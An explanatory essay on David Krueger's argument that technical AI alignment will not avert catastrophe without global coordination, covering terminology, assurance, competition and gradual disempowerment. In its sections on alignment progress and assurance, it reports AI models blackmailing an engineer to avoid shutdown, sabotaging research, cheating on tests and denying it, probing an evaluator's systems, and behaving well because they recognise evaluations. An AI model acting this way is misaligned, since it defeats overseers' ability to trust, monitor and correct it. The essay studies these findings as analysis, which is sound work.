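# David Krueger's argument that technical alignment will not avert an AI catastrophe without global coordination

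## Krueger's argument and the terms it uses

David Krueger is a machine-learning researcher who argues that AI alignment, the technical effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want, will not by itself prevent a catastrophe. He expects alignment methods to keep improving, but not by enough, and he thinks even well-aligned systems could lead to disaster. He therefore argues that the companies and governments able to build the most dangerous systems will have to agree not to build some of them.

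Krueger is himself a technical AI researcher. He took his doctorate in Montréal, where he studied under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind current AI, in which a network learns from examples instead of following programmed rules). He was an assistant professor at Cambridge from 2021 to 2024, and now works at the Université de Montréal and at Mila, Quebec's AI institute. According to his Mila profile, *David Scott Krueger*, he aims to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI through advocacy and governance as well as research. In 2023 he initiated a public statement, signed by the heads of leading AI companies, that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. He also joined the founding team of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but soon quit. He told Henri Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a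 Political Power Grab?* (2026), that the job had kept him from public outreach and that safety testing was too immature to give real assurance. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns to end the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people in all areas.

Krueger gave a short version of the argument in *David Krueger*, a profile from his Cambridge years on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He called advanced AI "an unprecedented global coordination challenge" and wrote that technical work might matter a good deal but would probably not decide the outcome. The profile also lists the technical problems he wants to work on, and it names reward modelling (training a model to predict what people prefer, then using its predictions to train the AI system) as among the most promising short-term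 approaches to alignment. So Krueger thinks alignment research is useful but insufficient.

Krueger expanded on his argument in a long interview with Michaël Trazzi for the podcast The Inside View, released on 7 January 2023. In the highlights, which Trazzi (2023) published as *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions*, Krueger says, "I don't think alignment is a problem that can be solved." He expects alignment to improve steadily but fall short of a very high bar. On coordination, he says people will need to be able to agree not to pursue a certain line of development, or not to deploy a certain kind of system for now. He says the people who already worry about extinction cannot bring this about alone, which is one reason he regrets that they and mainstream machine-learning researchers understand each other so poorly. He also attributes most of the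 risk to safety-performance trade-offs (choices in which making a system safer makes it slower, more expensive or less capable) during development and deployment, and less to a shortage of research.

Krueger is pessimistic even without assuming a machine of unlimited intelligence. In the same highlights, he describes a story familiar from the online forum LessWrong, in which a confined system answers one yes-or-no question a day and still works out what the outside world is like. His intuition is that this would not happen, and he wants researchers to test such intuitions. But he thinks a system with narrow knowledge could learn very fast once it got out.

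Krueger has continued to make the case, most recently in a conversation with the writer Robert Wright that NonZero Newsletter (2026) recorded in August. His claim about alignment has shifted a little. He told Mattila that the open problems of alignment, testing and interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its outputs) could take decades, or could be "effectively unsolvable" for the kind of systems that developers now build. This is weaker than saying that nobody can solve alignment, and easier to defend. It also changes the case for holding back, which has no end date if the problem has no solution. If the research is merely slow, an agreement has to last only as long as the research does.

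### The terms

Whether alignment is enough depends on what the word means, and Krueger has long complained that his colleagues use it for several things. In early 2023 he distinguished three uses: getting AI systems to do what we want, getting them to *try* to do what we want, and the whole effort to stop AI from killing everyone. He wanted to keep the word for the second, which researchers call **intent alignment**, meaning that an AI system tries to do what its user or developer wants. The first use is too broad, he argued, because it describes most AI research. The third suggests that alignment is the only way to make AI safe.

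The word "tries" matters. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who made the narrow definition popular, gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for someone who really prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because alignment concerns motives and not knowledge or skill. The gap runs the other way too. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026) recalls GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate the names of fruit if a user typed the start of a bilingual list for it to continue, yet it did not follow instructions. It had the ability, and alignment techniques supplied something like the inclination. (Krueger's own usage is not perfectly tidy. The same post glosses intent alignment as the AI *behaving* as intended, which lets ability back in.)

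**Value alignment** also requires the system to act in accordance with someone's values where nobody has given an instruction. A translation app only needs to translate on request, but an agent that runs a person's affairs has to guess well about things its owner never mentioned. Krueger expects such agents to displace tools that wait for the next command, because the agents are more useful. He calls it an open question how close to perfect their values would have to be.

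**Assurance** is justified confidence that a system is aligned. A system could be perfectly aligned without anyone being in a position to know it. Krueger suspects that assurance is a harder problem than alignment, since developers shape a system's goals by trial and error in training rather than writing them down. He writes that when a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to the company's own staff. In testimony to a committee of Canada's House of Commons, Krueger said that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

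**Existential safety** means a low risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An early use of the term in Krueger's work is in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which considers only extinction because it is a concrete outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid. *ARCHES* distinguishes existential safety from ordinary AI safety with the example of a faulty self-driving car, which endangers individual lives but not the species. A remedy for the car might also work for far more powerful systems, or it might fail there and give people a false sense of security. According to Krueger's *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 partly to sound respectable, the phrase then came to cover almost anything, and "existential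 safety" caught on as a way to counter that loss of meaning.

As defined, intent alignment does not guarantee existential safety, because it describes one system and the person it serves rather than the state of the world.

### The quarrel over "alignment"

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and veteran of these debates, objected to Krueger's proposal to keep the meaning of "alignment" narrow. He held that "AI alignment" had meant the whole problem from the start. He cited a page from about 2015 on which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, defined alignment as the overarching study of how to develop advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes. Dai also cited a 2017 document in which Christiano himself used the word for building systems that "robustly advance human interests".

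Christiano answered that in 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's own organisation, had called a system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is close to the narrow sense. He said that the word suggests pointing a machine in a direction, and that virtually every problem people discussed under that name was a problem of that kind. Once it was clear that Yudkowsky's page was as old as Dai said, Christiano accepted it as evidence of an early broad usage, but not as proof that the word "clearly" had the broad meaning.

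Besides precedence, Dai cared about the definition's effect on research. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, he had worried that the narrow definition draws attention away from urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems. Christiano agreed that nobody should set research priorities by how a term is defined. Krueger thought the history was unimportant and wanted good terms for the future.

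Krueger's argument depends on how "alignment" is defined. If the word covers whatever makes advanced AI turn out well, then an aligned AI cannot cause a catastrophe, and "alignment is not enough" is false by definition. Even a treaty that kept a dangerous system off the market would count as alignment work. Christiano complained that such a broad definition includes AI ethics, and also research that makes AI more capable, as long as the outcome improves.

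The narrow meaning does not settle whether Krueger's claim is true. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, has argued that a system which tries to do what people want could certainly make mistakes but seems much less likely to cause extinction. He and Krueger can accept the same definition and still disagree about how much risk remains.

### A reconstruction in four premises

Krueger makes his points in scattered places, but they can be reconstructed as an argument with four premises. The numbering and wording are not his.

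1. Alignment methods will improve, but they will not reach the reliability that existential safety demands.
2. Competition leads developers to deploy systems below that level.
3. Systems that do what their users or developers intend can still bring catastrophe.
4. Only agreement among all capable developers, across countries, can prevent this.

From these it follows that technical alignment will not avert a catastrophe without global coordination.

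The argument needs both premise 1 and premise 2, because unreliable methods would do little harm if developers refused to release systems they could not trust. Krueger argues that developers do release such systems because existential safety is a common good. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other safety researchers, Krueger (2023) said that the developer collects the profit from a risky system while everybody bears the risk.

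Premise 3 describes a second way disaster could happen, even if engineers have solved both alignment and assurance. Krueger asks what would happen if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, and doubts that existing laws and norms would hold. A technical breakthrough would therefore prevent only the first kind of disaster, and a critic has to rebut the arguments for both. The two arguments are logically separate, but competition contributes to both dangers. Krueger writes in his 2026 post that competitive pressure may do more than human wishes to determine which values AI systems end up with, so evidence that competition is mild would weaken both arguments.

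Two of the premises are weaker than they look. Krueger says that nobody knows how aligned is aligned enough, which makes it hard to be sure that alignment methods will fall short. His best defence is that when failure means extinction, not knowing whether a system is aligned enough is already a reason to hold it back. That is sensible, but it makes premise 1 mainly about assurance (whether we can tell that a system is aligned enough) rather than alignment. Premise 3 is only that catastrophe *can* follow, but to justify a drastic remedy, catastrophe has to be likely enough to matter. Krueger told Mattila that the end of humanity is "more likely than not" on the current course, but that estimate covers all routes combined.

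### From "insufficient" to "necessary"

The argument depends most on premise 4. In the published highlights of the interview, Krueger moves directly from the claim that alignment will not be enough to the claim that people will need to coordinate, but the second does not follow from the first. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) defends a thesis very close to premises 1 and 3 and concludes that alignment should complement political and institutional measures. A reader could accept all of that and still rely on national law rather than global coordination.

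Premise 4 is best read as the claim that coordination is necessary to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Krueger thinks humanity might survive without an agreement, but that nobody should take that gamble. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI and says that other measures may reduce the risk, "but not to an acceptable level". Krueger also told Mattila that things have a good chance of turning out fine on the present course. Even when read this way, premise 4 holds only if the alternatives fail to reduce the risk enough.

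National regulation is the most familiar of them. Mattila asked whether governments could simply forbid AI systems to control money or make certain decisions. Krueger replied that AI is software which people can run on their own computers, that open-source versions follow within roughly a year, and that enforcement would require unprecedented surveillance. These are objections to rules on how people *use* AI. A national limit on *building* the most powerful systems would fail only if builders elsewhere carried on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that they would. It describes the race as a collective action problem, cites Elon Musk's belief that it would go on without him, and concludes that a halt needs "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". That might at first mean only a handful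 of governments, because Krueger stresses that very few firms and places produce advanced AI chips, and he would rely mainly on the United States and China for enforcement.

A careful developer might instead get far enough ahead to use its lead to work on safety. Krueger's 2023 talk suggests that the lead would not last. People take weeks to discuss results and reach a decision that a machine could make in milliseconds, so insisting on human deliberation slows a developer down. Premise 3 also applies here. If the winning developer's systems obey only that developer, the result is an extreme concentration of power, which Krueger does not count as a solution.

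The remaining hope is that each generation of AI systems will help align the next. Krueger objects that the successors may work quite differently from today's models and need different techniques, and that a capable system may "play nice" while people are checking it. People would have to know that the helper was trustworthy before relying on it, which is the assurance problem again. David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British research programme on safeguarded AI, is more hopeful about what AI systems could become. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explains why he now takes the bodhisattva, Buddhism's figure of compassionate wisdom, as a target for alignment. He puts the chance of doom at 5%, which would still be too high for Krueger, who said in the 2023 talk that he would want to turn down a billion dollars if accepting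 it carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody.

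## Whether alignment can be made reliable enough under competition

Krueger considers a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody too high, and he doubts that alignment methods will ever meet that standard. One reason is that developers train AI systems by trial and error, which he compares in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* to training a dog with treats. Systems trained this way have always misbehaved some of the time, so they are more or less aligned but never perfectly.

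Training by reward also makes it hard to be sure what a system has learned. A dog that has learned not to steal food and a dog that has learned not to steal it while its owner is watching behave the same when the owner is there. The owner can leave the room and set up a camera, but that test fails if the dog is better than the owner at spotting cameras. This is partly why Krueger expects today's methods to break down on more capable systems.

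In his 2023 talk, Krueger added that the dangerous system may be a combination of many parts rather than a single language model. He expects people to connect models to other software, physical machines and one another without understanding all the parts, much as they have done with the internet. A model that passed its tests in isolation could then become part of a larger system that nobody has tested.

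These are grounds for doubt, not proof. Engineers often get reliable results from unreliable parts. If two monitors each miss one dangerous action in a thousand, and their failures are independent, together they miss only one in a million. But a system clever enough to fool one monitor will probably fool the other, so nobody can count on that independence.

### Why deployment matters more than research

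Krueger worries less about a shortage of research than about how developers use the research they have. Whatever the state of research, a developer can make a system safer by testing it for longer, limiting what it may do, or having a person approve its actions. Better research makes some of these measures less burdensome, but Krueger told Trazzi that he does not expect the trade-offs to disappear.

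Krueger's main example is keeping a human in the loop, meaning that people review what the AI does before it goes further. He contrasts weeks of discussion with a machine's milliseconds, which overstates the advantage of removing people, because experiments take time too. But the pressure to remove people grows as everything else speeds up. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run takes 30 days and people then discuss it for 14. Dropping the discussion shortens the cycle from 44 days to 30. If AI cuts the run to one day, the discussion takes up 14 of the 15 days, and a rival who skips it moves 15 times as fast.

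Krueger uses the same point to answer a common objection to pausing AI development, known as the hardware overhang, which is that chips would pile up during a pause and progress afterwards would come in a dangerous rush. He replies that taking people out of the loop will one day speed up progress far more than any stock of unused chips.

A developer could compromise by having people review only the most important decisions, such as whether to train a successor. That would cost much less, but someone would have to know in advance which decisions were important.

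### The billion-dollar system

Safety is expensive because of the need for speed, and a developer might refuse to pay for it because most of the expected loss falls on other people. Krueger gives the example of a system that earns $1 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. The valuation that follows is an illustration and not his own. If each life is worth $10 million, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $80 billion, or 80 times what the developer gains. The developer's own life accounts for only $10 of that loss. Even a developer who cares about a thousand friends and relatives as much as themselves has only about $10,000 more at stake, compared with the $1 billion gain.

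The calculation omits both benefits and harms. Customers also benefit from the system, and if they gain $79 billion, the world breaks even. But the $80 billion excludes everyone who would have been born later. The example also assumes that the developer knows the risk, when nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of extinction for a real system. The developer therefore has to guess, and has a strong incentive to guess low because it earns $1 billion if the guess is low enough.

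Small risks also add up. If developers deployed a million such systems with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A million systems earning $1 billion each would bring in several times what the world economy produces in a year, so this is not a forecast. But a thousand systems with a one-in-a-thousand risk each give the same 63%. If the systems share a hidden flaw, they will tend to fail together or not at all, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower.

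### The ditch of danger

Krueger also argues that better alignment can make the world less safe for a while, an idea he calls the "ditch of danger". Developers have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is not much use. As alignment improves, the system starts to do valuable work and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge, although it still makes mistakes and nobody knows quite how it works. The overall risk is the chance that somebody deploys the system multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

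| Alignment | Chance of deployment | Chance of catastrophe if deployed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Partial | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Very good | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Moving from poor to partial alignment makes the system four times safer to use but raises the overall risk more than twentyfold, because people now want to use it. Krueger had suggested in his 2023 post on terminology that a moderate improvement in alignment might mainly increase demand for AI.

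The same table supports more alignment research if the bottom row is achievable, because stopping halfway would leave systems aligned well enough for people to deploy but not well enough to be safe. If developers will deploy a system anyway, better alignment can only reduce the risk. Companies already sell chatbots to anyone who wants one, so better alignment will hardly make their deployment more likely. Krueger's worry applies more to jobs that people do not yet trust AI to do alone, such as running a company. The level of alignment at which people would hand over the job, but at which doing so would still be unsafe, differs for each of these jobs.

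### Lowering the alignment tax

Researchers who put technical work first can reply that competition makes developers neglect safety only when safety is expensive. Their research can lower the alignment tax, their term for the extra cost of an aligned system. If an aligned system costs 50% more than an unaligned one, developers who pay the extra will lose customers to those who don't, and only an enforceable agreement will stop developers from abandoning alignment. If it costs 1% more, most developers will pay out of prudence, and an agreement has to deal only with the few who refuse. So each technical advance reduces how much coordination the world needs.

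This reply depends on how much developers will spend on alignment and whether that spending produces progress. Christiano debated both questions in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company. Christiano predicted that the leading laboratories would put 5–50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. He expected concern about risk to delay AI by three to six months if the danger was significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario where things were going badly. He thought longer delays would run into institutional and political obstacles.

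Alfour expected only 1–5%, and doubted that even generous funding would achieve much. Engineers improve a product by measuring how well it works, but he thought people were bad at breaking an abstract idea like alignment into parts they could measure. He also expected methods that worked in the laboratory to fail outside it. For example, a system that can keep notes on the internet no longer stores all its information in its neural network, where researchers can look for it with their tools.

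Christiano thought researchers could get plenty of feedback before any AI system is strong enough to overpower real people. They can give a system a deliberately weak overseer, see whether it learns to cheat or disable that overseer, and check whether a proposed remedy stops it. He also described how AI could help people supervise AI. A single network learns both to propose plans and to judge them, so whatever it learns for the first task is available for the second. People use its judgements to score a sample of its plans, and training favours the kind of plan that scores well. Alfour asked how the network would judge plans more dangerous than any in its training. Christiano asked in return why it would learn to make such plans if it could not learn to judge them.

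Christiano also worried that researchers might demonstrate the danger clearly and still gain only a short delay, because the problem was hard to fix or the risk hard to estimate. A system trained on human ratings might also fail only after it had become more capable than the raters, so earlier experiments would not reveal the fault. The main remaining disagreement was about scale. Alfour feared that well-aligned models would become parts of larger systems that were not aligned, which is close to Krueger's picture of models plugged into everything. Christiano accepted that the usual alignment techniques would not help with this, but expected aligned AI systems to be better than people at solving it.

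Even Christiano's forecast therefore gives Krueger's argument considerable support. A delay of one or two years is enough if the remaining problems can be solved in that time, but it barely helps if they take decades.

Krueger hates the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and have an aligned system. Some researchers speak of a negative tax, because they think alignment makes a system perform better. Krueger answers that they are ignoring most of the trade-offs, many of which concern assurance. Training a model to be honest may not make it perform worse, but checking whether the training worked takes time, and a developer in a race may not want to wait.

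### How much alignment has improved

Recent experiments suggest that alignment training itself can take few resources. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which Anthropic's AI model, Claude, sometimes sabotaged research or blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut it down. They first trained one version, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

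A dataset 28 times smaller then worked just as well, although it contained no such temptations. In it, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the AI gave thoughtful advice. In a separate experiment, the researchers used documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs to cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

The advice experiment supports Krueger's critics, because the training improved behaviour in situations very different from the training data. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test score without improving behaviour in separate audits. They warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect while barely reducing it. A company in a hurry could easily do the same and believe it had solved the problem.

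In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude agents try to correct ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs), in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For all ten faults, the top method also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

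The best AI methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who tackled seven of the faults. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had one attempt each and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The retrained model scored 65% on a simulated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

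So for faults that researchers can measure, the alignment tax looks small. The study also illustrates Krueger's point about people in the loop. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them, so another copy of Claude approved the code. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. They also worry that harder faults will show up only in tasks that last for days, which would slow experiments and could make alignment improve more slowly than capability.

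Some researchers think most alignment work is done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research. He argues that models learn human values from human writing, and that developers can fail many times without catastrophe because no new model will be far enough ahead to take over. Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

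Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is hopeful for a different reason. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, so could an automated researcher of human ability, and that such a researcher is near. But Transformer quotes him as saying that the field is still "on easy mode", because today's models are not really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger makes a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he calls current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

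### Whether developers can tell

The evidence on assurance is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character may affect some situations and leave others unchanged. This is consistent with the success of the advice data, since Kutasov and colleagues also saw narrower training fail. But it means developers cannot assume that a remedy that works in one setting will work in another.

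Tests are also becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which Krueger briefly joined under its earlier name, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It describes a test of an unreleased version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such a model might behave just as well when it does not think it is being tested, but testers cannot easily check.

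In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda recalls that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment because it recognised them as tests. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the same model's near-zero rate of blackmail to its training on similar scenarios. On either explanation, the score was a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

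Developers can also monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works, but this is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team hopes to make up for this by inspecting a model's internal activity directly.

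Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. UK AISI tested five leading models on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it. In one case, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

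Automated research could add to the problem. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that using AI agents to help build the safety case for each new generation of agents could convince developers that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Leike's automated researcher would therefore have to produce results that people can check, but the ten faults in Chen's study were unusually easy to check.

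The evidence therefore supports premise 1 mainly as a claim about assurance. On premise 2, companies already deploy AI agents with growing autonomy, although UK AISI says that developers cannot yet guarantee that these agents will behave as intended. Krueger would predict this, but it does not fully test the premise. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues judged that models were not yet capable enough for a fault such as a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, so a company could release a model with such a fault without risking everybody's lives.

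Some experts who think alignment is achievable still share Krueger's distrust of the incentives. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that safe AI is possible, but companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" and will not do so without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on how much effort people put into reducing it. By his estimate, political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

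## Whether aligned AI could still lead to catastrophe

Krueger doubts that catastrophe would be averted even if researchers solved alignment and every AI system tried to do what its user or developer intends. In a 2023 talk, Krueger imagined everybody waking up a thousand times smarter. Nobody would have an alignment problem, because people's minds already serve their own ends. But laws and norms work partly because most people aren't clever enough to get round them, and Krueger expects that many would immediately start to exploit flaws that nobody exploits today.

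In a second version, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wakes up a million times smarter and nobody else changes. The two versions correspond to two kinds of alignment. If AI systems obey their users, everybody gains power at once, which might look a little like anarchy. If they obey their developers, a few people gain power over everyone else.

The thought experiment shows that alignment doesn't settle conflicts between people, since an AI system that helps a thief to steal is aligned with the thief. The experiment suggests, but doesn't show, that these conflicts would end in catastrophe, because judges, police officers and legislators would wake up smarter too, and might close loopholes as fast as others found them. It also assumes that the change happens overnight, which leaves no time to adapt. Krueger concedes that norms might keep up if the change came smoothly enough.

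The Altman version raises the question of what counts as a catastrophe. If one man ruled the world, a human would still be in control, but most people would call that a catastrophe. Krueger told Mattila that rule by a handful of AI owners is possible in the near future but would probably not last. Many of his critics also fear concentrated power, but they deny that aligned AI would leave *nobody* in charge.

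### Many people, many systems

Krueger had this concern well before the talk. In their 2020 report, Critch and Krueger wrote about delegating tasks to AI systems because it was unclear what "alignment" would mean with many people and many systems. When one person delegates to one system, the problem is roughly intent alignment. They call this the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society. But they predict that soon after one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, other people will want a share in that system or build their own.

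*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* discusses a podcast interview in which Andrew Critch, then at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, compared the difficulty to air pollution, which nobody wants but every driver adds to. Critch expected companies to solve the one-person problem for profit, since nobody will buy a system that does not do what anyone wants. He saw no such profit in making everybody's systems work well together. So he thought solving alignment would move powerful AI from the laboratory into the economy, perhaps before anyone was ready for the consequences.

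### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Krueger and several colleagues described how people could lose control without a war or a takeover. In this process, which they called gradual disempowerment, human influence shrinks as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture.

Their argument starts from why institutions serve people at all. Laws and elections are part of the reason, but institutions also depend on people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even culture has had to keep people alive and productive, because a society whose customs did neither would not last.

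AI gradually removes companies' and governments' need for people. A company gains by replacing a worker with AI that does the job better and more cheaply. A government that can live on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, much as rulers who live on oil money depend less on the public. Competition sustains this, because companies and countries that insist on human decisions fall behind those that do not. As people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to resist losing it in others. For example, people without wages have less political influence, and a government that no longer needs them may not protect their income.

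Krueger told Mattila that companies face pressure to "adopt or die". For example, a furniture company might use an AI to propose prices, designs and suppliers for managers to approve. A rival lets its AI act without approval and responds to the market in minutes. The furniture company loses orders, so its managers start to review only the largest decisions, and later none. By this point, insisting on human judgement looks like negligence, and Krueger suggests that shareholders could sue a listed company for doing so.

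The shareholders are now richer, but those who also let AI manage their money get richer still. Krueger says people become a "conduit" for AI's decisions. Their AI decides how to spend the money in their bank accounts. Every system has done what its owner asked, but Krueger thinks human decision-makers did much to keep companies serving human interests. Without them, he says, there might eventually be many successful companies, with AI systems producing and consuming everything, and no people alive.

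People could still switch the machines off, but Krueger compares this to giving up fossil fuels. Everyone would have to act together, and each has a reason to carry on.

The early steps of this story are easier to believe than the last one. Managers have an obvious reason to stop approving prices, but it is much less clear why shareholders who still own the company would let it starve them.

### Christiano's reply

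Critch had already faced this objection in 2021, when he published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person or machine causes it. In one, automated companies form a "production web" whose members can supply one another with everything they need. The web grows until it has used up or destroyed the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people depend on.

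Christiano asked why companies would do this if their AI systems were aligned with the shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade and reinvest its profits, but would hand over its wealth when the shareholders asked. If oxygen were running out, its AI chief executive would work as hard to secure oxygen as to secure electricity. It would have warned the board long before, giving people time to negotiate rules to prevent the disaster. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, added that people could ask aligned systems to design better ways for AI systems to cooperate.

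In Critch's reply, the board itself removes the safeguard. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping the meetings, but any board that stopped alone would fall behind.

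Christiano thought an AI that kept its board members happy while leading them to their deaths was a central example of misalignment. Critch saw alignment as a matter of degree and thought boards would trade some of it for speed. Part of this is another dispute over terminology, but they also disagreed about how much a company gains by neglecting human interests.

Christiano thought ruthlessness gains companies very little. Suppose that investors save 99% of their income on average, and one saves only 95%. Christiano estimated that the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before that investor's share of the world's wealth fell by about half. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share falls by only about a third, which makes his case stronger.) He added that taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers. Critch accepted that supporting people would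 be cheap in the long run, but he thought ruthless companies could pull ahead early through a series of advantages, each too small to alarm regulators.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, thought that governments would step in. He said that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for roughly 40% of the world economy, and that AI and computing were even more concentrated. He argued that leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that unregulated competition was going to kill them along with everyone else. He therefore expected them to behave as they have with nuclear weapons, which they have avoided using on each other, rather than as they have with climate change. Still, he said that the United States and China "might well wreck the world" by knowingly taking enormous risks, although he thought it unlikely. Critch saw at least a 10% chance that a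 race between cultures would end in extinction this century.

Another participant suggested that leaders might hand military decisions to intent-aligned AI systems that were bad at bargaining. The systems would make threats in good faith, and the threats would set off a war too fast for anyone to stop. Intent alignment does not rule out such mistakes. Shulman answered that systems powerful enough to run a war should also be able to forecast the danger. Christiano's side therefore thinks a catastrophe of this kind is possible, but that it would take either a failure of alignment or a very serious mistake.

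### Who keeps control

Ryan Greenblatt raised a similar objection to the 2025 paper and argued that people might not even need to cooperate. Shareholders, board members and politicians all want to keep their power. If an honest AI told them that some arrangement would take it away, they would choose a different one out of self-interest. Greenblatt does not object to AI making the decisions, as long as people ultimately decide how to spend the profits.

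A commenter gave the example of a company that spends $5,000 a month on one human worker and the same on five AI workers, each as good as the human. A rival spends the whole $10,000 on AI and gets ten workers instead of six. Greenblatt agreed that people might quickly lose their jobs, but said this was different from every human losing control. He also put the cost of feeding everybody at about 1% of world output, a share that would shrink as AI made the world richer. The commenter replied that living as comfortably as people do today costs far more than food.

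Krueger answered Greenblatt with a simple model. Two teams of people and AI systems compete for a week, and the more powerful team survives. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same, but also wants to be sure its people stay in charge. Krueger predicts that team A will survive but its people will lose control.

Greenblatt replied that if alignment is solved, team B's AI can pursue power in the same way and let its people decide later how to use that power. Team B would then have almost an even chance of winning. He accepted that the odds are much worse if team B still has to solve alignment. In his example, team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If it stops for a month to work on safety, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, and the chance of that is one in three. If the safety work succeeds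 half the time, the chance of winning with an aligned AI is 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six. But in that case the disaster is caused by unsolved alignment, as Greenblatt had been arguing.

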